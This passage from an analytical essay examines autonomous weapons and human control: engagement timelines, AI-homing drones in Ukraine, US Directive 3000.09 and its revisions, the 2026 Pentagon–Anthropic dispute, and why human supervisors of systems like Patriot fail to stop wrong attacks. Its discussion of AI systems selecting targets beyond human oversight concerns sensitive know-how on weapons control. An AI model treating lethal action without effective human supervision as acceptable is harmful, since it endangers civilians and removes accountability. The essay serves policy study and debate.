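| 50 m/s (a slow propeller drone) | 284 s | 36 s |
| 300 m/s | 34 s | 4 s |
| 600 m/s | 9 s | 1 s |
| 900 m/s | 1 s | 0.1 s |

The figures in the last column are based on a separate decision about each missile. An officer who saw eight objects approaching from the same direction at the same speed could instead order the ship to engage them all, and would have the full 34 seconds for that one decision. But if one of the eight was an airliner, the order would cover it too.

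A navy could also try to give the officer more time. To provide 34 seconds against the missile at 900 m/s, it would have to detect the missile about 50 km away. A missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon of a ship's radar until it is perhaps 25 or 30 km away, so the navy would need an aircraft or another ship further out to spot it. Halving the tracking time to 5 seconds would help less and leave the officer only about 6 seconds.

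### Defences already in service

US Navy crews change the operator's role according to the threat. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a person normally controls the Phalanx gun directly and switches it to an automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a person can track and engage. Horowitz adds that ships have recently used the gun in the Red Sea against missiles from the Houthi movement in Yemen, and that the Navy has used it safely for decades. In 1991, however, the Phalanx on the US frigate Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoy material and hit the battleship Missouri.

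Guns that protect bases on land have even less time. Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that Germany's Mantis could open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about 3 km away. A mortar shell travelling at, say, 250 m/s would cover that distance in 12 seconds. If an operator took 5 more seconds to approve the shot, the shell would be about 600 metres from the base when the guns opened fire. Peter Singer put the time available to override C-RAM, the land-based Phalanx, at half a second, which is long enough to press a button by reflex but not to examine a radar track.

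Israel kept an operator in the loop for Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. The system's software predicts where each rocket will land, so the defenders can ignore those heading for open ground. According to Human Rights Watch, the operator then decides almost instantly whether to fire. A short warning time therefore doesn't always force an army to remove the operator, although it may leave the operator very little time to think.

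Mass attacks have become much larger since 2012. Russia attacked Ukraine with 7,503 long-range drones in May 2026, an average of 242 a night, and with 892 in a single wave, according to Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS, 2026). Many of these drones are slow, and one flying at 50 m/s would give the officer in the example above almost five minutes. But if 66 of them approached together, the officer would have about 4 seconds for each, as with the eight missiles. The wave of 892 lasted a night and the following day, so no single crew faced all of it.

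When nobody can judge each target as it arrives, people have to make their decisions earlier. The essay on The Cove calls this "human-starts-the-loop". It gives the example of Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships against air and missile attack. Before deploying, crews set limits on what Aegis may engage, and they would set different limits for the crowded Persian Gulf than for the open Pacific. They watch the system even in its automatic mode, but they know they may not be able to interrupt it in time. They therefore put most of their effort into getting the program right before they switch it on.

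### When the radio link fails

Jamming is a different problem, because the operator may have enough time but can't reach the weapon. A remotely piloted drone sends video to its operator and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the operator loses the picture, the controls or both. Troops often place jammers close to whatever they want to protect, so the link tends to fail in the last seconds of an attack.

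Russia and Ukraine both responded by letting the drone's own computer steer the last part of the flight. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes how this works on the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood. The operator finds a target on the screen and locks the homing system onto it. The software then tracks the object in the camera picture by its contrast and movement, and corrects the flight path. If the link to the operator fails, the drone continues to the target. The software cannot tell a tank from a tractor, so the operator has to identify the target before locking on.

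This kind of homing is now common. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the much more expensive Lancets, and Bondar writes that every mass-produced Molniya has basic AI functions. AI targeting spread to Ukraine's short-range drones in 2025 and to its longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to the website Trench Art. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry recommended buying from six of seven manufacturers after testing how well their drones homed in on moving ground targets, according to the Ukrainian news report *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (Shpodareva, 2026).

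The military benefit seems large. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drone strikes that succeed from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Ukrainian forces expected these drones to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than on an exact point, so the estimate is a poor measure of precision. It also does not measure whether a drone can distinguish a military target from a civilian one.

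A person can choose the target even if the drone finishes the attack alone. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could keep adjusting their course after losing the signal. Ukraine and Russia also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect. The cable keeps the operator in control to the end, but it adds weight, so the drone carries less explosive and can't stay in the air as long.

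Jamming can cut a drone's link before its operator sees the target, which gives an army a reason to let the drone select the target itself. A preprogrammed drone can still hit a building whose position is known, but it can't find a truck that has moved. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, described an alternative in which someone tells the drone which way to fly and what a warehouse looks like, and the drone attacks the first warehouse it finds.

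The shortage of operators adds to this pressure. One pilot normally flies one drone at a time, and pilots have become targets. RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* (2025) reports that Russia formed a unit called Rubicon to hunt Ukrainian operators, and Kyiv Post reports that Ukraine targeted about 10,000 Russian operator positions in May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, wanted operators to control drones from any city in the country, and eventually wanted the drones to be autonomous. Moving pilots to a distant city would protect them and keep them in the loop, but it would require just as many pilots and a link that the enemy can jam.

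### The V2U and other drones that select targets

The best-known drone that may select its own targets is Russia's V2U. Ukrainian military intelligence first spotted it at an event in Kazan in September 2024 and released details the following June, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Just Security dates its deployment to February 2025. The V2U carries a warhead of up to 3 kg and has a range of 40 to 60 km, or over 100 km with a petrol engine. Its software recognises objects in the camera image and runs on a small commercial computer, the Nvidia Jetson Orin.

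The strongest evidence that the V2U drone can operate alone is Bondar's report that those Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external link. The ones intercepted in June and July contained mobile-network modems, which would have allowed an operator to contact them. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

She also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. The drones appeared to select the target independently, but an operator may have redirected them, since those that Ukraine intercepted over the next two months still had modems. Bondar also infers from images that V2Us recognise one another by markings on their wings.

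Less is known about what the V2U looks for. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* reports that it searches for matches with stored images of valuable equipment, such as tanks, rocket launchers and air defences. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes its autonomous targeting as hard to assess because it is unclear which targets the developers trained it on. In May 2026 Russian troops used V2Us against gas stations in Kharkiv, according to Gwara Media. There seem to be no public figures for how many V2Us Russia has launched or how many have hit their targets, so nobody outside the two armies can say whether the drone selects targets well.

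In the most detailed case from 2026, a Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and that it selected its exact target, probably propane tanks, once it was nearby. It hit a wall before reaching the target.

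Ukrainian investigators found no antennas on the drones. They found an unencrypted Nvidia computer containing images of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of object the drone could recognise. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war, although Nvidia confirmed from photographs that two similar drones contained its computer.

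If the investigators are right, a person chose the gas station, and the drone's software selected only which part of it to hit. Blaming the AI for an attack on a civilian site would overlook the person who sent the drone there. In Beskrestnov's example of the first warehouse, the software would decide much more, because nobody has chosen the particular warehouse.

Ukraine has also tested autonomous weapons. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, told New Scientist about a 2024 trial in which the drones were to attack everything they found in a certain area, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the company sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and that two Russian soldiers died. The drones sent back no video, so the claim depends heavily on the company's word. According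 to Meduza, Fedorov said in 2026 that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

The V2Us without modems and the Zaporizhzhia drone make it hard to doubt that such weapons exist, though some observers have. In June 2025, ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* noted that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on more than a dozen interviews, found that no weapon could yet navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot.

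But such drones do not yet dominate the war. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating on a battlefield within a few years. In November 2026, AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study, described Russian work on jet-powered drones and cruise missiles that would find their own targets.

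### Missiles, people and planned attacks

The argument from speed is most convincing when the target is a munition. A missile flying towards a ship has nobody in it and will probably kill people if nothing stops it. The crew can't warn it off or wait to see what it does.

Attacks on people usually leave more time. If soldiers at a checkpoint first notice someone 150 metres away, walking towards them at 1.5 m/s, they have 100 seconds before the person arrives. A car at 15 m/s covers 300 metres in 20 seconds. That is little time for a frightening decision, but the soldiers can use it to shout, fire a warning shot or lower a barrier.

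Planned attacks leave even more time to decide. The essay on The Cove supports automatic fire against missiles but accepts only a human in the loop for ordinary drone strikes, because the operators have "minutes to hours" to decide. Some targets appear only briefly, though. A rocket launcher may drive under trees within a minute and fire on a town that evening, so a delay can lead to deaths on the attacker's side too. Delay is still usually less dangerous for an attacker, who loses an opportunity but can try again, than for a ship's crew under attack, who may not survive it.

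The essay nevertheless objects to a rule that would allow autonomous weapons only for defence. It questions why shooting down an aircraft 100 miles away would count as defensive, but using an autonomous weapon to destroy the same aircraft at its home airfield would count as offensive. The difference between attack and defence is indeed unclear. But an aircraft parked at its airfield is not seconds away from hitting anyone, so a shortage of time can't justify leaving the person out of that attack.

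Jamming can justify autonomy even when there is no hurry, since an operator who has an hour to decide still can't control a drone without a link. But an army can choose where to use self-targeting drones. It could send them at a column of tanks that a scout has just seen in open country, and use drones controlled through fibre-optic cables in a town. Jamming is a much weaker reason to let a drone search a city for targets, because it is likely to meet civilians there and nobody can call it off. McAuliffe worries that armies will deploy such drones anyway, and will put their military value ahead of human decisions about proportionate force and harm to civilians.

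### Fast mistakes and escalation

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive, raised a different objection in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). A weapon that acts too fast for people to keep up also makes mistakes faster than they can correct them. If its software has a flaw or meets a situation its designers did not foresee, the weapon may keep attacking the wrong targets until someone regains control or it runs out of ammunition.

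The harm depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how long a person needs to stop it, and how many weapons share the flaw. Suppose a fault causes a weapon to mistake ordinary trucks for rocket launchers and attack one every 30 seconds. If a supervisor needs five minutes to notice and stop it, it will attack ten trucks. Twenty weapons running the same software could hit 200. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how an average error rate can mislead, because it doesn't show whether many errors happen at once. Soldiers also mistake trucks for rocket launchers, but they don't all do it at the same time.

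Scharre's larger worry was escalation. In *Army of None* (2018), he compared autonomous weapons with automated share trading. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by nearly a tenth and largely recovered in well under an hour, as trading programs reacted to the market and to one another. Stock exchanges can now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody can impose a halt on two hostile armed forces. One navy's weapon might misread a manoeuvre and fire, and the other navy's weapons might fire back automatically. The two countries' leaders would then have to respond to a battle neither had ordered, even if both had hoped to avoid a war.

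Supporters of faster weapons argue that the slower side loses. Danylo Tsvok, a senior Ukrainian defence official responsible for AI, warned that democratic states may become unable to defend themselves effectively if they do not invest in AI, according to Euromaidan Press' *AI makes it possible to automate parts of kill chain* (2026). Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former top commander, predicted that Ukraine would have to win the race for full autonomy by 2027.

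The argument that an enemy might build faster weapons anyway is hard to dismiss for a country already under attack. Ukraine would gain little by holding back if Russia did not. The argument is less persuasive in a crisis before fighting has begun, when avoiding an accidental war may matter more than saving a few seconds. Both sides can also make the same argument, and if each builds faster weapons because the other might, both have less time to decide and neither gains a lasting lead. An agreement to keep people involved could leave both safer, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it because an army could change a weapon's software after they left.

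A navy could reduce the risk of escalation without waiting for an agreement. It could let a ship's gun destroy incoming missiles automatically but require an officer's order before the ship fires at whoever launched them. Requiring that order would not slow the ship's defense against the missiles.

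## The US view: human judgment without a required place in the loop

The US Department of Defense prefers to decide weapon by weapon how involved people must be in an attack. Its policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let people exercise judgment over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack or monitor the weapon.

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a revised version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive is an internal order, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. It binds the Pentagon and the armed forces but not the Central Intelligence Agency, which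 was flying armed drones when the first version appeared. It also does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

### Three classes of weapon

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the munition. Homing missiles also qualify if crews use them in a way that makes the seeker likely to detect only the selected target when it switches on.

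Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. These systems include operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, which are designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The table compares these classes with the 2012 loop categories. Most of the matches come from Human Rights Watch's April 2013 *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*.

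| What the weapon does | 2012 loop category | US class | "Fully autonomous" to Human Rights Watch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only targets that an operator has selected | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Selects and attacks targets, and an operator can stop it in time | On the loop | Autonomous (operator-supervised) | No |
| Selects and attacks targets, and an operator watches but cannot stop it in time | On the loop in name only | Autonomous | Yes |
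| Selects and attacks targets, and nobody supervises it | Out of the loop | Autonomous | Yes |

If a gun chooses its own targets while an attentive operator stands ready to stop it, the Pentagon calls it autonomous, but Human Rights Watch does not call it fully autonomous. An official and a campaigner can therefore agree on every fact about such a weapon but disagree about whether the United States uses autonomous weapons.

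Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon also treat poor supervision differently. Human Rights Watch would put a poorly supervised weapon in the class that states should ban. The Pentagon already considers the weapon autonomous, so poor supervision can only remove the label "operator-supervised" and an exemption from review that depends on it. The US test covers the weapon's design and the damage it may do, but sets no minimum reaction time for the operator. A gun that gives its operator half a second before the first burst might pass if the operator can stop later bursts before they do serious harm. Fifty aircraft might also pass individually, although one person could not supervise all fifty.

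### What the directive asks of people and machines

Both versions require designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither defines "appropriate". A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

Some of the other requirements are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Testers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time the commander intended and, since 2023, within the intended area. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator.

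Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for rocket launchers for 30 minutes. If it finds a launcher in that time, US rules do not require anyone to approve the attack, but it has to stop or ask for instructions if it has found nothing when the time is up. The commander has exercised judgment by choosing the valley, the time limit and the type of target. Before the armed forces may use the drone, senior officials have to decide whether that is an appropriate level of judgment, which depends on what else is in the valley and how well the drone recognises launchers.

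### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces put it into operational use. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

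Formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so engineers can do a good deal of early work before any senior official has to approve it. Human Rights Watch wanted reviews from the earliest stage.

At the first review, officials mainly check the design and plans to verify that the weapon allows for human judgment, that it takes account of risks to people and things other than the target, and that lawyers have made a preliminary assessment. At the second, they look for evidence from tests and verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. This matters for weapons that use machine learning, because their developers may retrain the software every few weeks, and somebody has to judge when many small changes add up to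 a substantial one.

The 2023 version exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming

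The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior approval, but only for use against "materiel" targets, which means equipment. Such attacks can still kill people inside the equipment. The 2012 version instead excluded "selecting humans as targets" from its exemption for supervised weapons. A sentry gun that fires at people unless a soldier overrides it would need senior approval, but the directive doesn't forbid it. The Red Cross would forbid such a weapon.

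The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. The argument from speed supports it less well, because nobody is aboard an uncrewed boat and the exemption is not limited to fast or mass attacks. Its military purpose is to stop an enemy from destroying such boats cheaply. That is a reason to protect equipment, but a mistaken shot could kill people on a passing vessel.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", a phrase the directive doesn't define. The 2012 version stated that a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 version drops this statement, but it separately requires the military services to conduct legal reviews, and the waiver doesn't cover that requirement. The waiver doesn't cover the duty to allow for human judgment either, so it removes the check by senior officials but leaves the rules in place. Congress has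 since passed a provision on notifying it of waivers, which appears in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

### Did the policy ever require a human in the loop?

In 2013 Human Rights Watch welcomed the directive's "basic requirement that a human being be 'in the loop'" for decisions to use lethal force, and called the directive "in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons". It reasoned that the text allowed autonomous weapons to use only non-lethal force, and that senior review was a way to waive the ban on lethal force. It therefore described the provision for waiving that review in cases of urgent need as a loophole within a loophole. The original text was also due to expire after ten years, which made it look like a temporary halt. The version with the administrative changes of May 2017 has no expiry date.

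Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 revision of its directive on autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy at the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, wrote in 2022 that US policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop.

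The text supports Horowitz and Allen. Neither version contains the words "in the loop". The paragraph that Human Rights Watch read as a prohibition lists the weapons that can go through the department's ordinary approval procedures, and the next paragraph sends all others to the senior officials. The senior review is therefore a second route to approval, not a waiver of a ban. The U.S. Department of Defense also defined an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human intervention after activation, and then explained how officials could approve one. That procedure would be pointless if every weapon had to have a human in the loop.

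Under the 2023 text, reviewers must look for human judgment in the weapon's "planning and employment processes". A commander can therefore exercise the required judgment before the weapon has found a target, which makes it hard to read the duty to allow for human judgment as requiring a person to decide on each attack.

Human Rights Watch was more accurate about the practical effect in 2012. Few programme managers would choose to go through two reviews by three of the department's most senior officials if a semi-autonomous design would do. The procedure may well have discouraged autonomous weapons without prohibiting them.

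One clause in the 2012 version resembled a requirement to keep a human in the loop. It applied to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, and barred a drone that lost its radio link from selecting new targets by itself. The 2023 version omits this clause. The omission has a limited effect, because the clause was only a condition for using the ordinary approval procedures, and a drone that failed to meet it could still go to senior officials for approval. Under the 2023 version, a drone designed to choose its own targets when an enemy jams the link has an autonomous mode, so it still needs senior review.

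The revision did little else to limit autonomous weapons. It added a flowchart, ethical principles for artificial intelligence and a working group to help programme managers through the process. It also replaced "human operator" with "operator", but defined an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) concluded that the revision had not radically changed the policy and was "an inadequate response" to the risks.

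In June 2026 a Defense Department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive does not require a human in the loop, though the official may have been describing what the armed forces usually do, or using the phrase loosely to mean that a person is involved somewhere.

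### The case for a flexible standard

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject, the US government explained in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that "appropriate" is a flexible term. The right amount of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. For example, an officer considering a strike on a house needs to know who is inside, while an officer defending a ship in the open ocean can set the limits in advance and let the gun fire.

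A single rule about the human's place in the loop would work badly in one of these cases. The US standard avoids this problem because its requirements depend on what people need to decide in each setting.

The directive also sets rules on testing, training and displays, which the loop categories don't cover. These rules are meant to keep operators from misreading the screen or trusting a sensor in conditions where it hasn't been tested, such as fog.

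This argument explains why the standard has to vary, but not why the Pentagon alone should decide how. A treaty could also set different rules for different weapons, as the Red Cross proposal does.

### Two objections

Critics object that nobody outside the Pentagon can tell what "appropriate" means. Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet the standard. The text doesn't settle the question, and a lawyer could defend either answer.

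A vague standard such as "reasonable care" can work. Courts have applied it to drivers and doctors for generations, and people know roughly what it requires because judges publish their decisions. The Pentagon doesn't publish its weapon reviews, and in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a full account would reveal to an enemy how the weapon recognises its targets. But the department could publish the number of weapons it has approved and rejected, or describe how it would judge an imaginary case. Without such information, outsiders can't check whether the standard ever excludes a weapon the armed forces want.

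Mark Gubrud, a physicist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, argued in a 2013 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the directive clears the way for them instead of holding them back. He was particularly concerned about semi-autonomous weapons, which do not need the senior review. Such a weapon may find targets, track them, recommend one and guide the missile, so that the operator only has to give the final command. An army that has built and tested such a weapon could make it autonomous by removing that step.

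The directive partly addresses Gubrud's objection. It requires senior review for a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and for one that becomes autonomous through modification. An army that removed the last human step without approval would violate the policy. But the change might take only a few lines of code, and in a war the deputy secretary could waive the review. Gubrud is right that most of the engineering can be finished before senior officials see the weapon.

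His objection is stronger where the classification is doubtful. He later pointed to the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Pentagon treated as semi-autonomous. In a 2013 test, according to *The New York Times*, the missile lost contact with the crew that had launched it and then chose which of three ships to hit. The Pentagon answered that people had selected the target beforehand. Whether that answer holds depends on how narrowly they had described the target, because since 2023 the directive has stated that a general class of targets, such as one model of tank, is not a "specific target group". The 2023 version also requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt, but these documents are not public.

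### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its contractors, quarreled publicly over the gap between what the directive permits and what officials say they intend. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove necessary for national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but it objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces may do.

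On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then told his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defense contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

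Because the directive does not require a human in the loop, Anthropic's condition on weapons ruled out some that senior officials may approve. The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that elected governments should set the rules for their armed forces. But when it gave its assurance about human involvement, it was stating a present intention, which it could abandon without breaking or even changing the directive.

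The choice of terms also mattered. Anthropic used "fully autonomous" for weapons without people in the loop. A contract that instead excluded every "autonomous weapon system", as the Pentagon defines the term, would have covered supervised missile defences, which hardly anyone in the dispute was trying to stop.

### The White House memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09. The department must then review the directive every year to keep up with changes in AI.

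The memorandum gives few instructions about what the update should contain. The update has to respect the chain of command and fit a general policy of adopting AI faster. That policy also calls for systems that are reliable and "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This resembles supervising a weapon more than approving its attacks. Correcting the software after a wrong attack could even satisfy the definition, which does not require anyone to be able to stop the attack.

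Other clauses respond to the kind of dispute the Pentagon had with Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* connects this second clause with the dispute. If agencies apply these clauses strictly, AI companies will find it harder to limit autonomous weapons through their contracts, and the limits will have to come from the directive or from Congress.

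A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a rushed update. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if a new version shortened testing, sped up the introduction of weapons or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. His trust is partly justified because soldiers do not want weapons that might attack their own side, but they have less reason to insist that weapons reliably spare other people.

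It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. A new version could weaken the policy considerably while keeping the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". For instance, the department could extend the exemptions to weapons that attack people, or let a lower-ranking official conduct the review. A new version could also be stricter. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software, from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would cover programs the directive now leaves out because they do not fire anything.

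### The defense bill in Congress

Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill for 2027. The draft would write into law the duty to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

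The bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law, NOTUS reported. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. The armed forces could not let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and could not use it to plan attacks without an appropriate level of human judgment. The draft does not explain what that judgment would consist of. The reporting duties might gradually clarify this, because Congress would learn of cases in which a weapon attacked the wrong target and could ask who had made which judgments.

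The House Armed Services Committee sought to close a different gap. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so it does not apply to a program that only draws up a list of targets, even if officers approve the whole list within minutes. Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran in 2026. The committee's version would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change".

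In June the Senate draft had not reached the floor, and a defense bill becomes law only after both chambers agree on one text and the president signs it. Existing law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes to the directive within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. If enacted, the Senate's wording would prevent a future defense secretary from deleting the duty to allow for human judgment, but the secretary would still decide how much judgment is "appropriate" unless Congress or a court defined that word.

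## Whether a supervisor can stop a wrong attack in time

A human-on-the-loop weapon is safer than an unsupervised one only if its supervisor can stop a wrong attack. The supervisor must be watching, notice the error, become sure enough to act, and act before the weapon does. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the supervisor would stop about two wrong attacks in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). In practice the steps are connected, because someone whose attention has drifted also takes longer to understand the situation.

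### How each step can fail

People stop watching because they get bored. A supervisor may spend weeks in front of a weapon that does nothing wrong. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) reports that in 2004 the general in charge of the US Army's air defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An alarm can bring the supervisor's attention back to the screen whenever the weapon selects a target.

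An alarm can't warn the supervisor that the computer has chosen the wrong target, because the computer hasn't detected the error. The supervisor usually sees only the computer's classification, such as a symbol that means "missile". To notice an error, the supervisor needs information that the computer lacks or has processed incorrectly, such as a flight plan, a radio call or a camera picture.

A careful supervisor of a ship's gun may rarely override it, even when the evidence is doubtful, because a mistaken override can also be deadly. Suppose an incoming missile would kill 30 sailors, but the object on the screen might instead be a friendly jet with two people aboard. An officer who wants to minimise expected deaths should hold fire only if the chance that it is the jet exceeds 30 ÷ 32, or about 94 percent. If the object might instead be an airliner with 200 people aboard, the threshold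 falls to about 13 percent (30 ÷ 230).

A supervisor can fail to stop a wrong attack because there is too little time, as with the half-second allowed to the operator of the land-based Phalanx, or because a warning doesn't reach the person at the controls. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea within about a minute, hitting one and missing the other, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that a legal officer elsewhere in the group noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and the warning spread while the ship could still fire. People had ordered those shots, so this problem can occur even with a human in the loop.

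### The Patriot and its two modes

The best-documented failures of supervision in combat involve the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Changing from semi-automatic to automatic mode therefore moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop. In both modes an operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

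Hawley, who worked on the Patriot from the late 1970s, learned that its engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an attack once it had begun.

At first, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. It came to rely on that mode in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step. Afterwards, it gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Hawley warned against this course in an unpublished 1992 paper.

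### The British Tornado

Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. Their equipment sent a coded query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

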